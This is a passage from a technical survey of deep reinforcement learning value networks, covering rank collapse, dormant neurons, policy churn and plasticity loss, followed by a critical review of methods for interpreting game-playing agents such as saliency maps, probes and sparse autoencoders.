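Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much variety remains in the last hidden layer of a value network. They ran a batch of stored experience through the network and recorded the layer's activations in a matrix with a row for each sample and a column for each unit (512 on Atari). Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into independent patterns, each with a singular value that gives its strength. Their measure, the effective rank, is the smallest number of patterns, counting from the strongest, whose singular values make up at least 99 per cent of the total. For example, if the singular values are 10, 5, 0.1 and 0.02, the top two make up 99.2 per cent, so the effective rank is 2.

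DQN agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded Atari play often ended with an effective rank of only 20 to 100. The rank also fell in agents that collected their own data, and it fell further when they made more updates per step of play. Kumar and colleagues varied the training to find out why:

| Training | Does the rank collapse? |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapped targets, four times as much recorded data | Yes |
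| Bootstrapped targets, fresh random weights for each round of targets | Yes |
| Bootstrapped targets, one fixed policy | Yes |
| Monte Carlo returns, one fixed policy | No |
| Correct values, computed exactly in a grid world | No |

These results suggest that bootstrapping is the cause. In a simplified mathematical model, each round of bootstrapping adds the reward to a shrunken copy of the previous estimates, and some patterns in those estimates shrink more than others. Suppose two patterns start at zero and each gains 1 from the reward every round, but one keeps 90 per cent of its strength from round to round and the other keeps 30 per cent. After ten rounds they reach 6.5 and 1.4, so the pattern that shrinks less increasingly dominates.

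Scores generally fell along with the rank, but later work found a looser connection. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) trained DQN agents on recorded play from nine Atari games, using twelve learning rates. The rank fell early in training, then rose, and later collapsed only at some learning rates. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the link between rank and performance as less straightforward than researchers had assumed, although a collapse to a very small rank reliably identifies agents that fit their targets poorly.

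A falling rank may be compatible with the finding that value networks come to resemble lookup tables, because update rank, the earlier measure, depends on every layer, while effective rank describes only the activations of the last hidden layer. The conditions also differed, since Kumar and colleagues saw the clearest collapses with fixed data or many updates per step of play.

Rank affects how easily a network's units can be interpreted. If 512 units carry only 50 patterns, many must be near-copies or mixtures of others. Switching one off may have little effect because other units carry the same signal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decorrelation* (2019) found many correlated features in a DQN agent playing Seaquest. A variant that learned less correlated features had fewer of them highly active at once, which the paper suggests may make them easier to interpret.

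A low rank can also mean that the task is simple. In a maze task in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), the coordinates x and y contain everything needed to predict the next state, so a network could learn to predict it perfectly with a layer of rank 2. Such a layer might be unusually easy to read.

### Capacity loss

A network can become slow to learn new predictions even while its current ones are good. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, call this capacity loss. They measure it by training the network on new random targets for a fixed number of steps and recording the remaining squared error.

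The researchers first trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, using 30 sets of targets in succession. A new random network generated each set, and the trained network started each set with the weights it had learned on the previous one. The remaining error grew from one set to the next, most of all in the smallest networks, but networks with about a million parameters got better at fitting new targets. The researchers then took saved copies of three kinds of Atari agent from different stages of training and trained each copy on random targets for 50,000 steps. In most games, later copies fit these targets modestly worse than earlier ones.

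Lyle and colleagues also measure the rank of the last hidden layer, but they count the singular values above a fixed threshold. With the four values from the earlier example and a threshold of 0.05, the count is 3. If every activation shrank to a thousandth of its size, the count would drop to 0, while the effective rank of Kumar and colleagues would still be 2. The fixed threshold therefore detects a layer whose activations are all shrinking towards zero.

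Sparse reward encourages this kind of collapse. In Montezuma's Revenge, some agents never score a point, so a network that outputs zero for every input fits its targets perfectly. Lyle and colleagues found lower ranks in this game than in Pong, where rewards are frequent. In a version of Pong with rarer rewards, one agent learned the game only after its rank recovered.

To test whether collapse was holding agents back, they added ten extra outputs to the network and trained them to match scaled-up copies of their initial values. With this change, a DQN variant that had never scored in Montezuma's Revenge started to score, although it still explored only by occasional random moves. Appending the activations of a separate random network to an agent's last hidden layer did not help, which suggests the extra outputs work by changing how the earlier layers learn. The extra outputs also slowed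 progress in some other games, including Asteroids.

Capacity loss mainly matters for performance, because it limits what a network can learn next. It also affects probing if a layer's representation collapses completely, which leaves a probe almost nothing to decode there. In less severe cases, a network can lose capacity without its representation losing rank. In games with frequent rewards, agents became worse at fitting new targets without a consistent fall in rank.

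### Dormant neurons

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each unit by dividing the average size of its activation over a sample of inputs by the layer's average. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. In a layer of four units with average activation sizes of 2, 1.5, 0.48 and 0.02, the layer average is 1, so only the last unit is dormant at a threshold of 0.1.

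The share of dormant units rose steadily in DQN agents trained on Atari games. To find out why, Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier on small photographs. The number of dormant units fell when the labels stayed fixed, but jumped each time the researchers shuffled the labels during training. Dormant units also accumulated in agents trained on fixed recorded data, but not in agents with fixed random targets. Changing targets therefore seem to contribute much more to dormancy than changing data.

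Pruning units as they became dormant did not change the agents' scores. Because pruning is a causal intervention, this result shows that the agents were not relying on those units, so a researcher can mostly ignore them. However, *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that dormancy depends on which inputs the researcher samples. A unit that is dormant in ordinary play might respond in a room the agent rarely reaches.

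According to *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), Sokar and Castro found in 2025 that the layer with the most inputs has the most dormant units. In the standard Atari network, that would be the fully connected layer, where each unit has 3,136 inputs. This layer holds most of the network's parameters, so a good part of them may be idle.

Dormant units also affect performance. Sokar and colleagues developed ReDo, which gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output barely changes. DQN's performance normally collapses when it makes many more updates per step of play, but with ReDo its performance improved. Resetting randomly chosen units or the most active ones, rather than dormant ones, made performance collapse.

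Later work shows that dormancy is an incomplete measure. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) found that, in a newer design with residual connections (which add a block's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales a layer's activations), ReDo misses units that can no longer learn. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) reports that, in systems of several agents, a different criterion is better than dormancy at identifying the units worth repairing. Dormant units are also not always common. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) found almost none on HalfCheetah or in Kinetix, another benchmark.

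### Policy churn

Policy churn is rapid change in the action an agent prefers. For a policy π before an update and π′ after it, Schaul and colleagues define the change in state s as

W = ½ · Σ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|

where the sum runs over the actions. If the agent always takes the action with the highest value, W is 1 when that action changes and 0 when it doesn't. The average over many states is the fraction in which the preferred action has changed.

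In a DQN variant trained on 15 Atari games, a single update changed the network's preferred action in about 9 per cent of states. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10 per cent of states, and the median guess was 1,000. At roughly the measured rate, the preferred action in an average state would change about a million times over ten million updates. In Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5 per cent of states after the score had stopped improving.

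Unlike rank loss, churn occurs even without bootstrapping. It continued when the researchers fixed the training data and when they replaced bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns. It dropped sharply only when they trained a linear function instead of a deep network. They attribute churn to noisy updates and shared weights, which together mean that training on 32 transitions can shift the values in every state. If two actions have values of 5.01 and 5.00, a tiny shift can reverse their order. A training method that widens the gaps between action values did reduce churn.

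Churn may help an agent explore. Agents that made no deliberate random moves after the start of training still learned many games. But their performance often collapsed when they chose actions with the delayed copy of the network, which removed most of the churn from their behaviour.

Because of churn, an explanation of why an agent moved left on one screen may hold for one saved network but not the next. A researcher can guard against this by checking several saved copies and looking at the gap between the action values. But churn measures changes in the preferred action, which can happen while the features stay nearly the same. Schaul and colleagues mainly studied value-based agents and have only a preliminary result suggesting high churn in some agents with a separate policy network.

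### The search for a common cause

Researchers now treat rank loss, capacity loss and dormant units as symptoms of plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. They have not settled on a cause. *AltNet* (2025) says the precise cause is unknown and uses performance as a stand-in for plasticity. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) links plasticity loss to the curvature of the training objective, and reports that a network can fail to learn even while its outputs remain stable.

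*SingularClip* (2026) describes several mechanisms, one of which is a side effect of layer normalisation. Doubling the weights before a normalised layer leaves the output the same but halves the gradients. Weights tend to grow during training, so learning gradually slows even if every unit stays active.

Plasticity loss also occurs in policy-gradient agents. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) found that when PPO agents draw each action from a bell curve, the width of the curve significantly affects how much plasticity the agents lose.

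Plasticity loss does not explain every failure. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to the observations and actions in three simulated control tasks. Plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training, but in the hardest noisy settings the main problem was instability in bootstrapped learning.

Making a network larger can also worsen the problem. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), large value networks with all their connections developed more dormant units and much weaker gradients late in training, while large networks with many connections removed mostly avoided this.

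### Networks with up to 1,024 layers

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) write in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* that agents given a list of measurements instead of a picture typically have networks of two to five layers. They trained networks with up to 1,024 layers to control simulated robots, using residual connections and layer normalisation to keep training stable.

The training objective is self-supervised. The agent receives a goal, such as a position to reach, and learns without a reward signal from the environment. One network turns the current state and action into a list of 64 numbers, and another does the same for a goal. Training brings the two lists closer together if the goal is a state that the agent reached later in the same episode, and pushes them apart if the goal comes from a different episode. A policy network learns to choose actions that make the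 state-action list close to the list for the commanded goal. The correct pairings come from recorded episodes, so the targets are not bootstrapped from the network's own estimates, but the data still change with the policy.

The scores below are the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent near its goal:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 |
| Ant U4-Maze | 11.4 | 286 |
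| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 |
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 |

Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers for Ant Big Maze and 64 for a humanoid in a U-shaped maze. On the open humanoid task, a 4-layer agent fell or threw itself towards the goal, while a 16-layer agent walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, a 256-layer agent vaulted over the wall. Performance in that maze continued to improve at 1,024 layers, although only the networks that compare states with goals were that deep. The policy network had 512 layers because its training became unstable at the start of the 1,024-layer run.

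Wang and colleagues compared what 4-layer and 64-layer networks had learned in a maze where the ant must first move away from its goal. The 4-layer network's values roughly followed straight-line distance to the goal, so they were high near the start even though a wall stood in between. The 64-layer network's values followed the route through the maze. On the humanoid task, the 64-layer network also spread out the representations of states near the goal, which the 4-layer network grouped tightly together. These pictures show that the networks' final values and representations contain information about the maze and the goal, but not how successive layers compute it.

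A deeper agent also collects better data, which could have produced these differences. To check this, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, collected by a third agent. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when the third agent was deep, but both did poorly when it was shallow. Depth therefore improves both the data an agent collects and what its network can learn from that data.

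The benefit also depends on the training method. Three methods with bootstrapped targets gained nothing beyond four layers. That fits the idea that moving targets make it harder for networks to benefit from depth, but stable targets were not enough, because agents that imitated recorded actions did not improve with depth either. Depth also did not help much when the self-supervised method learned from fixed recorded data.

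Later studies suggest that the extra layers are not always necessary or fully used. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) changed the same method to learn from sequences of three actions, after which a 2-layer network did about as well on one ant maze as a 16-layer network trained the usual way. *ANCRe* (2026) changed the connections between layers in 16-layer and 64-layer agents and concluded that standard residual networks underuse their depth. Wang and colleagues themselves found that, in the networks that compare states with goals, later blocks generally added less to the signal than earlier ones. A 64-layer network may therefore have far fewer than 64 levels of increasingly complex features.

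## Methods for reading a policy network and what each can prove

Nobody can tell from an agent's score, or from the number of its layers, which features it has learned. Researchers mainly use six methods to find out, and these differ in how much they can establish on their own:

| Method | What the researcher starts with | What comes out | What it can establish by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | The network and a screen | A picture of influential regions | The output is sensitive to those pixels |
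| Embedding | Activations on many screens | A two-dimensional map of the screens | The layer represents certain screens similarly |
| Probe | Activations, plus labels for a property | A small classifier and its accuracy | The layer contains the information |
| Causal intervention | An activation or weight to change, and a prediction | A change in behaviour, or none | The network uses what the researcher changed |
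| Sparse autoencoder | Activations without labels | A long list of candidate features | Certain patterns recur in the layer |
| Distillation | The network's actions on many screens | A readable substitute policy | The network behaves in a certain way on those screens |

Researchers who study individual units also use feature visualisation, which builds an artificial image that strongly activates a chosen unit. Another method they use is attribution with matrix factorisation, which condenses a layer's channels into a few groups before measuring their influence.

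### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency maps use the gradient, which measures how fast an output changes as each pixel changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found such maps hard to interpret, partly because following the gradient leads to screens that no game would display. They blur a small patch of the screen instead. For a patch centred on position (i, j), the altered screen is

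I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

where I is the original screen, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades with distance. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The saliency of the position is

S(i, j) = ½ · Σ [ u(a, I) − u(a, I′) ]²

where the sum runs over the actions, and u(a, I) is the policy head's output for action a before the conversion to probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues test every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80 by 80 screen takes 256 blurs. They make a separate map for the value head in the same way.

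Suppose the outputs for "up", "stay" and "down" are 2, 1 and 0. If blurring the ball changes them to 1, 2 and 0, the saliency there is 1. If blurring an empty corner changes them to 2, 1.1 and 0, the saliency there is only 0.005. But a bright patch doesn't always affect the choice of action. If a blur changed the outputs to 3, 2 and 1, the saliency would be 1.5, higher than for the ball, even though the action probabilities would stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between the outputs.

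Saliency maps changed what Greydanus and colleagues believed about their Pong agent. In ordinary video, the agent seemed to lure the built-in opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim for the top. The maps showed that as the ball approached, the policy was sensitive to the agent's own paddle and hardly at all to the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the ball and the opponent are predictable. This is plausible, but the agent also had a memory of earlier frames and the method blurs only the current one, so an agent that had tracked the ball until a moment earlier might produce the same map.

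Saliency was more clearly useful for debugging. A weak Ms. Pac-Man agent was sensitive to the corridors but not to the ghosts, which led the researchers to check the reward. They found that the agent received no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

The researchers also tested the method on agents whose strategy they already knew. They trained some agents to imitate an expert, with "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that showed the expert's next action. Control agents had random hint pixels. The two groups played so similarly that the researchers could not tell them apart by watching, but the maps clearly differed, with the hint pixels bright for the first group. Of 31 students who watched one agent of each type play Breakout, 35.5 per cent picked the control agent as the more robust before seeing the maps and 58.1 per cent afterwards. The method can therefore reveal that an agent relies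 on a cue when the cue occupies a separate part of the screen, but most questions about agents are harder to answer.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output among the units of the layer below and repeats this down to the pixels, so that the pixels' scores add up to the original output. They applied it to networks saved at different stages of learning Breakout. For each object, they divided the average relevance of its pixels by the average over the whole screen. The ball was relevant early, the paddle became more relevant as the agent learned to aim, and the corners where the agent dug tunnels through the bricks became relevant last. In Pinball, the heatmaps did not highlight the flippers at all. The agent scored by nudging the table so that the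 ball rolled back and forth over a switch, which anyone could confirm by watching it play.

The most convincing test in "Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn" used an image classifier that was not a neural network and seemed to recognise horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier's answer changed to "horse". The Breakout heatmaps have no comparable support. The order in which the ball, paddle and tunnel became prominent in them describes how the network's sensitivity changed, but does not establish what it had learned about each object.

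### Comparison with human gaze

One way to judge a saliency map is to compare it with where skilled people look. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison using blur-based maps for PPO agents in six Atari games. Agents reach screens that experts never see, so the researchers trained a model on eye-tracking data to predict where a person would look on any screen.

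Training made the agents' maps more human-like, raising their average correlation with the predicted gaze from 0.170 to 0.320, but more than half of the final correlation was already present with random weights. Guo and colleagues note that untrained networks are sensitive to visually conspicuous features. A bright ball on a dark background will probably stand out in the map of any convolutional network, trained or not.

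Similarity to human gaze also rose with game score during training (average correlation 0.813), but two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. A comparison across several training algorithms gives stronger evidence, since the better agents tended to have more human-like maps (average correlation 0.631 in five games).

Comparing the maps with human gaze may help to diagnose mistakes. Just before agents lost a life in Montezuma's Revenge, their maps were less like human gaze than usual, and in one example the map missed an approaching enemy. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps were more like human gaze than usual at such moments. One agent was sensitive to the ghost, as a person would be, but still ran into it. Guo and colleagues interpret the first pattern as a failure of perception and the second as one of decision. But gaze is an imperfect standard,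 because people remember things they aren't looking at. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the Breakout agent's map centred on the display of remaining lives, which matters in the long run even though people rarely look at it.

### Testing the maps by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of these didn't just name a salient region but also proposed an explanation for the agent's behaviour. Only three came with additional or more direct evidence. Some of the claims would be hard to refute with any experiment, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

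They then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of Breakout and Amidar (a maze game similar to Pac-Man) in which an experimenter can move objects or alter the score. If an explanation is right, changing the game should change the map in a predictable way.

| Explanation suggested by the maps | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent aims at a tunnel in the bricks | Shift or mirror the bricks, in some tests with the ball and paddle | The tunnel's saliency depended on where it was |
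| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score as a guide | Reset, randomise, freeze or count down the score | The agent earned less, but the score stayed about as salient |
| The Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies | Move enemies closer or further away | Saliency did not depend on distance |

The Breakout result shows that the agent has no general rule about tunnels, but the agent might still have a narrower rule for a tunnel where it usually digs one.

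The Amidar agent did worse when the displayed score was wrong, so it did depend on the score, as the saliency map indicated. Atrey and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned a lookup table from scores to actions, which is feasible because Amidar is deterministic and the score marks how far the game has progressed. But the map looked much the same whether the agent played normally or died early. It identified an influential part of the screen and gave almost no information about how the agent used it.

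The evidence covers two games and one training method. Still, the last of the three explanations, which came from watching many episodes, failed even before the researchers moved anything in the game. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, closer enemies weren't consistently more salient. People see patterns in these videos that a simple correlation would have ruled out. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and other methods to test them.

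In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025), Zuo, Khan and colleagues tested whether the salient pixels are enough to produce the agent's action. They kept the parts of the screen that a saliency map marked as important, replaced the rest with background, and checked how often the agent still chose the same action. They compared six methods, including their own, VisionMask, which trains a separate network to draw the map. RISE, designed for image classifiers, covers random parts of the picture and records the effect.

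| Environment | Greydanus and colleagues' maps | RISE | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 16.9% | 80.5% | 95.9% |
| Enduro | 27.4% | 90.3% | 98.7% |
| Seaquest | 44.6% | 92.0% | 99.6% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 46.1% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| VizDoom | 75.2% | 83.8% | 87.8% |
| Highway | 92.7% | 82.5% | 98.1% |

Zuo and colleagues attribute the low figures in the first column to blurring one patch at a time, which misses the joint effect of several patches. High figures also need careful interpretation. RISE does well largely because its maps spread importance almost evenly over the whole screen, so little of the screen is removed. VisionMask is trained to adjust its maps until the masked screen produces the agent's action, which is close to what the test measures. This training could also find pixel patterns that trigger the action but aren't the agent's usual reason for it. Over 89 per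 cent of the 63 people who saw VisionMask's maps found them helpful, but that measures how convincing the maps are, and people also found the earlier maps convincing.

### Maps of the last hidden layer

An embedding shows how a layer arranges thousands of screens, whereas a saliency map covers one screen at a time. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer in 120,000 states while trained DQN agents played Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They reduced the 512 numbers to 50 and then applied t-SNE. This method converts the distances between states into probabilities that two states are neighbours, then places the states on a plane so that the neighbour probabilities there match as closely as possible, which puts screens with similar activations close together.

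The researchers coloured the points by properties such as the ball's position or the oxygen level and described the clusters by hand. In Breakout, some clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left. The agent stayed in these clusters until it had finished the tunnel, then moved to clusters in which the ball bounced above or below the bricks. In Seaquest, the clusters split by oxygen level and by whether the submarine had picked up a diver.

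Zahavy and colleagues conclude that a DQN learns state aggregation, meaning that it treats a group of states as one, as if cells 2 and 3 shared a row in the corridor table. They call the aggregation hierarchical, meaning that the policy has stages, such as digging the tunnel and then using it. They examined only one layer, so their result can't show whether features grow more complex from layer to layer.

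Pixel similarity could explain much of the clustering, because Atari games have fixed scenery and two screens with the same bricks missing already look alike as raw images. One observation by Zahavy and colleagues suggests that pixel similarity is not the whole explanation. A bug sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel, and those states formed their own cluster with high estimated values, as if the tunnel were complete. An untrained network would have been a useful comparison, because any clusters in its last layer could not have come from learning.

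Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, repeated the analysis with games whose scenery varies. When they applied t-SNE to a standard PPO agent playing CoinRun, the states spread over the plane without forming clear clusters. They also found the method unstable, because using half as many states or a different random seed drastically changed the plot for the same network.

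They then added a module that learns a two-dimensional map during training, sorts states into eight clusters and feeds the cluster number back to the policy. The resulting clusters were stable and people could describe them, for example as "walking on a ledge before jumping to a higher one". The agent's scores hardly changed. Fifteen evaluators gave the clusters average ratings between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5 for consistency and usefulness. The researchers see this as evidence that deep reinforcement learning groups situations by meaning on its own. That conclusion seems too strong, because their module is designed to sharpen clusters and the ordinary agent showed none.

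The clusters did suggest a hypothesis about what the agent responds to. In the game Ninja, one cluster covers the final approach to a mushroom. In one episode, the agent's states stayed in that cluster while it paced back and forth on a ledge with no mushroom in sight. The researchers think it was responding to the wall on the right, which usually stands next to the mushroom. Moving the wall would test this explanation.

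### Probes

With an embedding, the researcher looks for structure and names it afterwards. With a probe, the researcher chooses a property in advance, such as whether the submarine's oxygen is low. A linear probe computes a probability from the layer's activations h on frame i:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only the probe's weights w and bias b, and leaves the policy network as it is. The loss over N labelled frames is

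L = −(1/N) · Σ [ yᵢ · log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) · log(1 − pᵢ) ]

where yᵢ is 1 if the oxygen is low and 0 if it isn't. When the oxygen is low, a prediction of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum and a prediction of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes are expensive.

Researchers usually prefer linear probes because a more powerful classifier could compute the property on its own. For example, a probe with enough layers could read the oxygen gauge directly from the pixels, and researchers would learn nothing about the policy network from its success.

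Even if a linear probe decodes a property perfectly, the network may not use that property. Suppose a layer has two units, one tracking the enemy's position and the other the oxygen level. If every later weight attached to the second unit is zero, the probe will still decode the oxygen level perfectly, but the oxygen level will have no effect on any action. This can easily happen in layers that the policy shares with a value head.

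A probe's accuracy needs several comparisons before it means much:

- Low oxygen may be rare. If it occurs in 5 per cent of frames, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95 per cent of the time.
- A probe trained on the raw pixels shows how much of the information was easy to decode from the start, and an untrained network of the same design shows how much survives random weights. Guo and colleagues' figure of 0.170 for untrained agents is a warning of how much that can be.
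- A probe trained on randomly assigned labels shows how much the probe can memorise.
- The test frames should come from different episodes. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the test frames into the training set.
- Other properties may change together with the chosen one. If oxygen always runs low late in a dive, the probe may be decoding elapsed time. Frames in which the two come apart can separate them.

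Researchers can also compare a probe's direction with individual channels, as they have done in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Causal interventions

To find out whether the network uses what a probe has found, a researcher can remove it and observe what the agent does. Let v be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Then

h′ = h − (v · h) · v

removes the part of the activations that lies along v. Adding a multiple of v instead should make the network behave as if oxygen were lower. The researcher predicts the effect beforehand, for example that the submarine will surface.

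Removing the component of h along v can give the rest of the network values it never received in training. If h = (1, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then v · h = 2.2 and h′ = (−0.32, 0.24), but a ReLU never outputs a negative number. A strange action might be a response to the −0.32 and have nothing to do with oxygen. Copying activations from another real frame (often called activation patching) keeps each activation in its normal range, although the combination may still be unusual.

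A good control is to change the activations by the same amount in a random direction. If that also sends the submarine to the surface, the effect isn't specific to oxygen. Greydanus and colleagues faced this problem when they tested their agents' memory. They shrank the memory vector by 1 per cent at each moment and found that Pong and Breakout agents were most affected just before the ball reached the paddle. Memory may matter most at that point, but they note that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance then.

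A lack of effect is also ambiguous, because near-copies of the changed units may still carry the same information.

In reinforcement learning, the effect of an intervention also grows over time. One changed action leads to a different next screen, and within seconds the agent may be in a situation that the unmodified agent would never have reached. The change in the next action's probabilities is therefore the cleanest measure of the intervention's direct effect, but showing whether that change matters for a strategy requires running whole episodes.

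Atrey and colleagues intervened on the game rather than the network's activations. Altering the score display in Amidar shows that the agent's behaviour depends on the display. It does not show which activations carry the score, or whether a probe for the score has found the representation that the policy uses. The evidence is strongest when changing the game and changing the activations both produce the same predicted behaviour.

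### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only properties that someone thought to look for. Looking at single units avoids this limitation but often fails, because many units are polysemantic neurons, which respond to several things that seem unrelated. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network packs in more features than it has units. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them again without labels. It rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set:

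z = TopK[ E · (h − b) ]

ĥ = D · z + b

L = ‖h − ĥ‖²

E and D are matrices of weights, b is a bias, and z holds the strength of each feature. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts E, D and b to make the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to the original h. Another common version replaces TopK with a penalty on the total size of z.

Sparse autoencoders have been used far more on language models than on game-playing agents. DuPlessie's *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* describes its work as the first to apply the method to a DQN. The agent was small and played Ms. Pac-Man with modest success. DuPlessie trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features and k = 50 on the 512 activations of the agent's last hidden layer.

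One of the clearest features, number 55, was active on about 1 per cent of frames, when Ms. Pac-Man was moving left along the bottom of the maze. It raised the values of continuing and of turning up, and lowered the value of turning back. Because only a linear step remains after this layer, the feature has a fixed effect on each action's value, which can be read directly from the weights. DuPlessie can therefore trace the computation through this last step, but how the earlier layers get from pixels to "moving left along the bottom" is unknown.

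About 80 per cent of the 2,048 features never became active in 1,000 test games. Of the roughly 410 that did, 50 were active on every frame, so the average one was active on about 12 per cent of frames. DuPlessie considers features that are active on more than 10 per cent of frames unlikely to be interpretable. Many features were active much less often than the average, but the interpretable ones may account for only part of what the layer does. DuPlessie also judged features by inspecting them, so it is hard to say how typical feature 55 is.

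A readable feature may not be something the agent learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Common quality scores, including automatic ratings of how interpretable the features were, were broadly similar to those for trained models. The same could easily happen with game screens. Frames with Ms. Pac-Man on the bottom row resemble one another, so even a random layer will give them similar activations, and a sparse autoencoder can assign them a feature. Training the same autoencoder on an untrained copy of the agent would show how many such features come from the screens alone. Testing whether the agent uses a feature also requires intervening on it, since good reconstruction shows only that the feature helps to describe the layer.

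### Distillation into a readable policy

In distillation, the researcher records which action the network takes in many states and trains a simpler model to choose the same actions, without examining the activations. The simpler model may be a linear rule or a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. It may also first predict concepts named by people, such as "ghost nearby", and then choose an action from them. Zahavy and colleagues suggest another version, in which a classifier assigns each state to one of their clusters and a separate rule chooses the action within each cluster.

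The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of N test states in which the copy and the network choose the same action:

F = (1/N) · Σ 1[ π_copy(sᵢ) = π_network(sᵢ) ]

where the bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. Policy churn gives a sense of scale: a network from Schaul and colleagues' experiments, compared with itself one update later, would have a fidelity of only about 91 per cent.

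A copy with high fidelity can still play very differently from the network. If the two agree 95 per cent of the time, and disagreements are independent, the chance of 100 successive agreements is about 0.6 per cent. The copy soon reaches states that never occurred in the network's own games, where nobody has measured its fidelity. To reduce this problem, researchers let the copy play, record the action the network would choose in each state the copy reaches, and add these examples to the copy's training data. They should also compare the rewards that the copy and the network earn, because some disagreements matter more than others. For example, turning Ms. Pac-Man a different way may be harmless in an open corridor but fatal in front of a ghost.

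Even if a tree or rule copies a network's actions perfectly, it explains only how the copy chooses them, and the network may choose them in another way. In Greydanus and colleagues' work, one group of imitation agents relied on hint pixels and the other on the game itself, yet nobody could tell the groups apart by their play. Copies that generalise better than the original network, as Lyle and colleagues' did, are less faithful to it, which is a drawback for someone who wants to understand that network.

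## Layered features in image classifiers and in agents that see

The best-known evidence for hierarchical features comes from two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories.

### From edges to objects in a classifier

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) looked for the photographs that most strongly activated each channel of a classifier with five convolutional layers. They then ran the network's steps approximately in reverse, from one strong activation back to the pixels, to see which pattern had caused it.

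| Layer | Typical patterns |
|---|---|
| 1 | Edges and patches of colour |
| 2 | Corners and other combinations of edges and colours |
| 3 | Textures, such as meshes |
| 4 | Parts, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs |
| 5 | Whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

These pictures show only what activates a channel most. A channel whose top photographs all contain dogs' faces may also respond weakly to many other things, and the classifier might not use it to label an image "dog". Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square over photographs and found that the probability of the correct label dropped when the square covered the object. Like the blurring in Greydanus and colleagues' saliency maps, this tests which parts of the picture affect the output, but it doesn't test any single channel.

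They also found that the lower layers settled after a few passes through the photographs, while the upper layers needed many more. An agent's data and targets keep changing, so its upper layers may never train under stable conditions for that long.

### Building the picture a unit prefers

A researcher who only searches through photographs can't tell whether a unit responds to a dog's face or to something that usually comes with one. Feature visualisation builds a new picture instead. It starts from random noise x and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the unit's activation a(x):

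x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here η is the step size. This is gradient ascent on the input, so the pixels change while the network's weights stay fixed.

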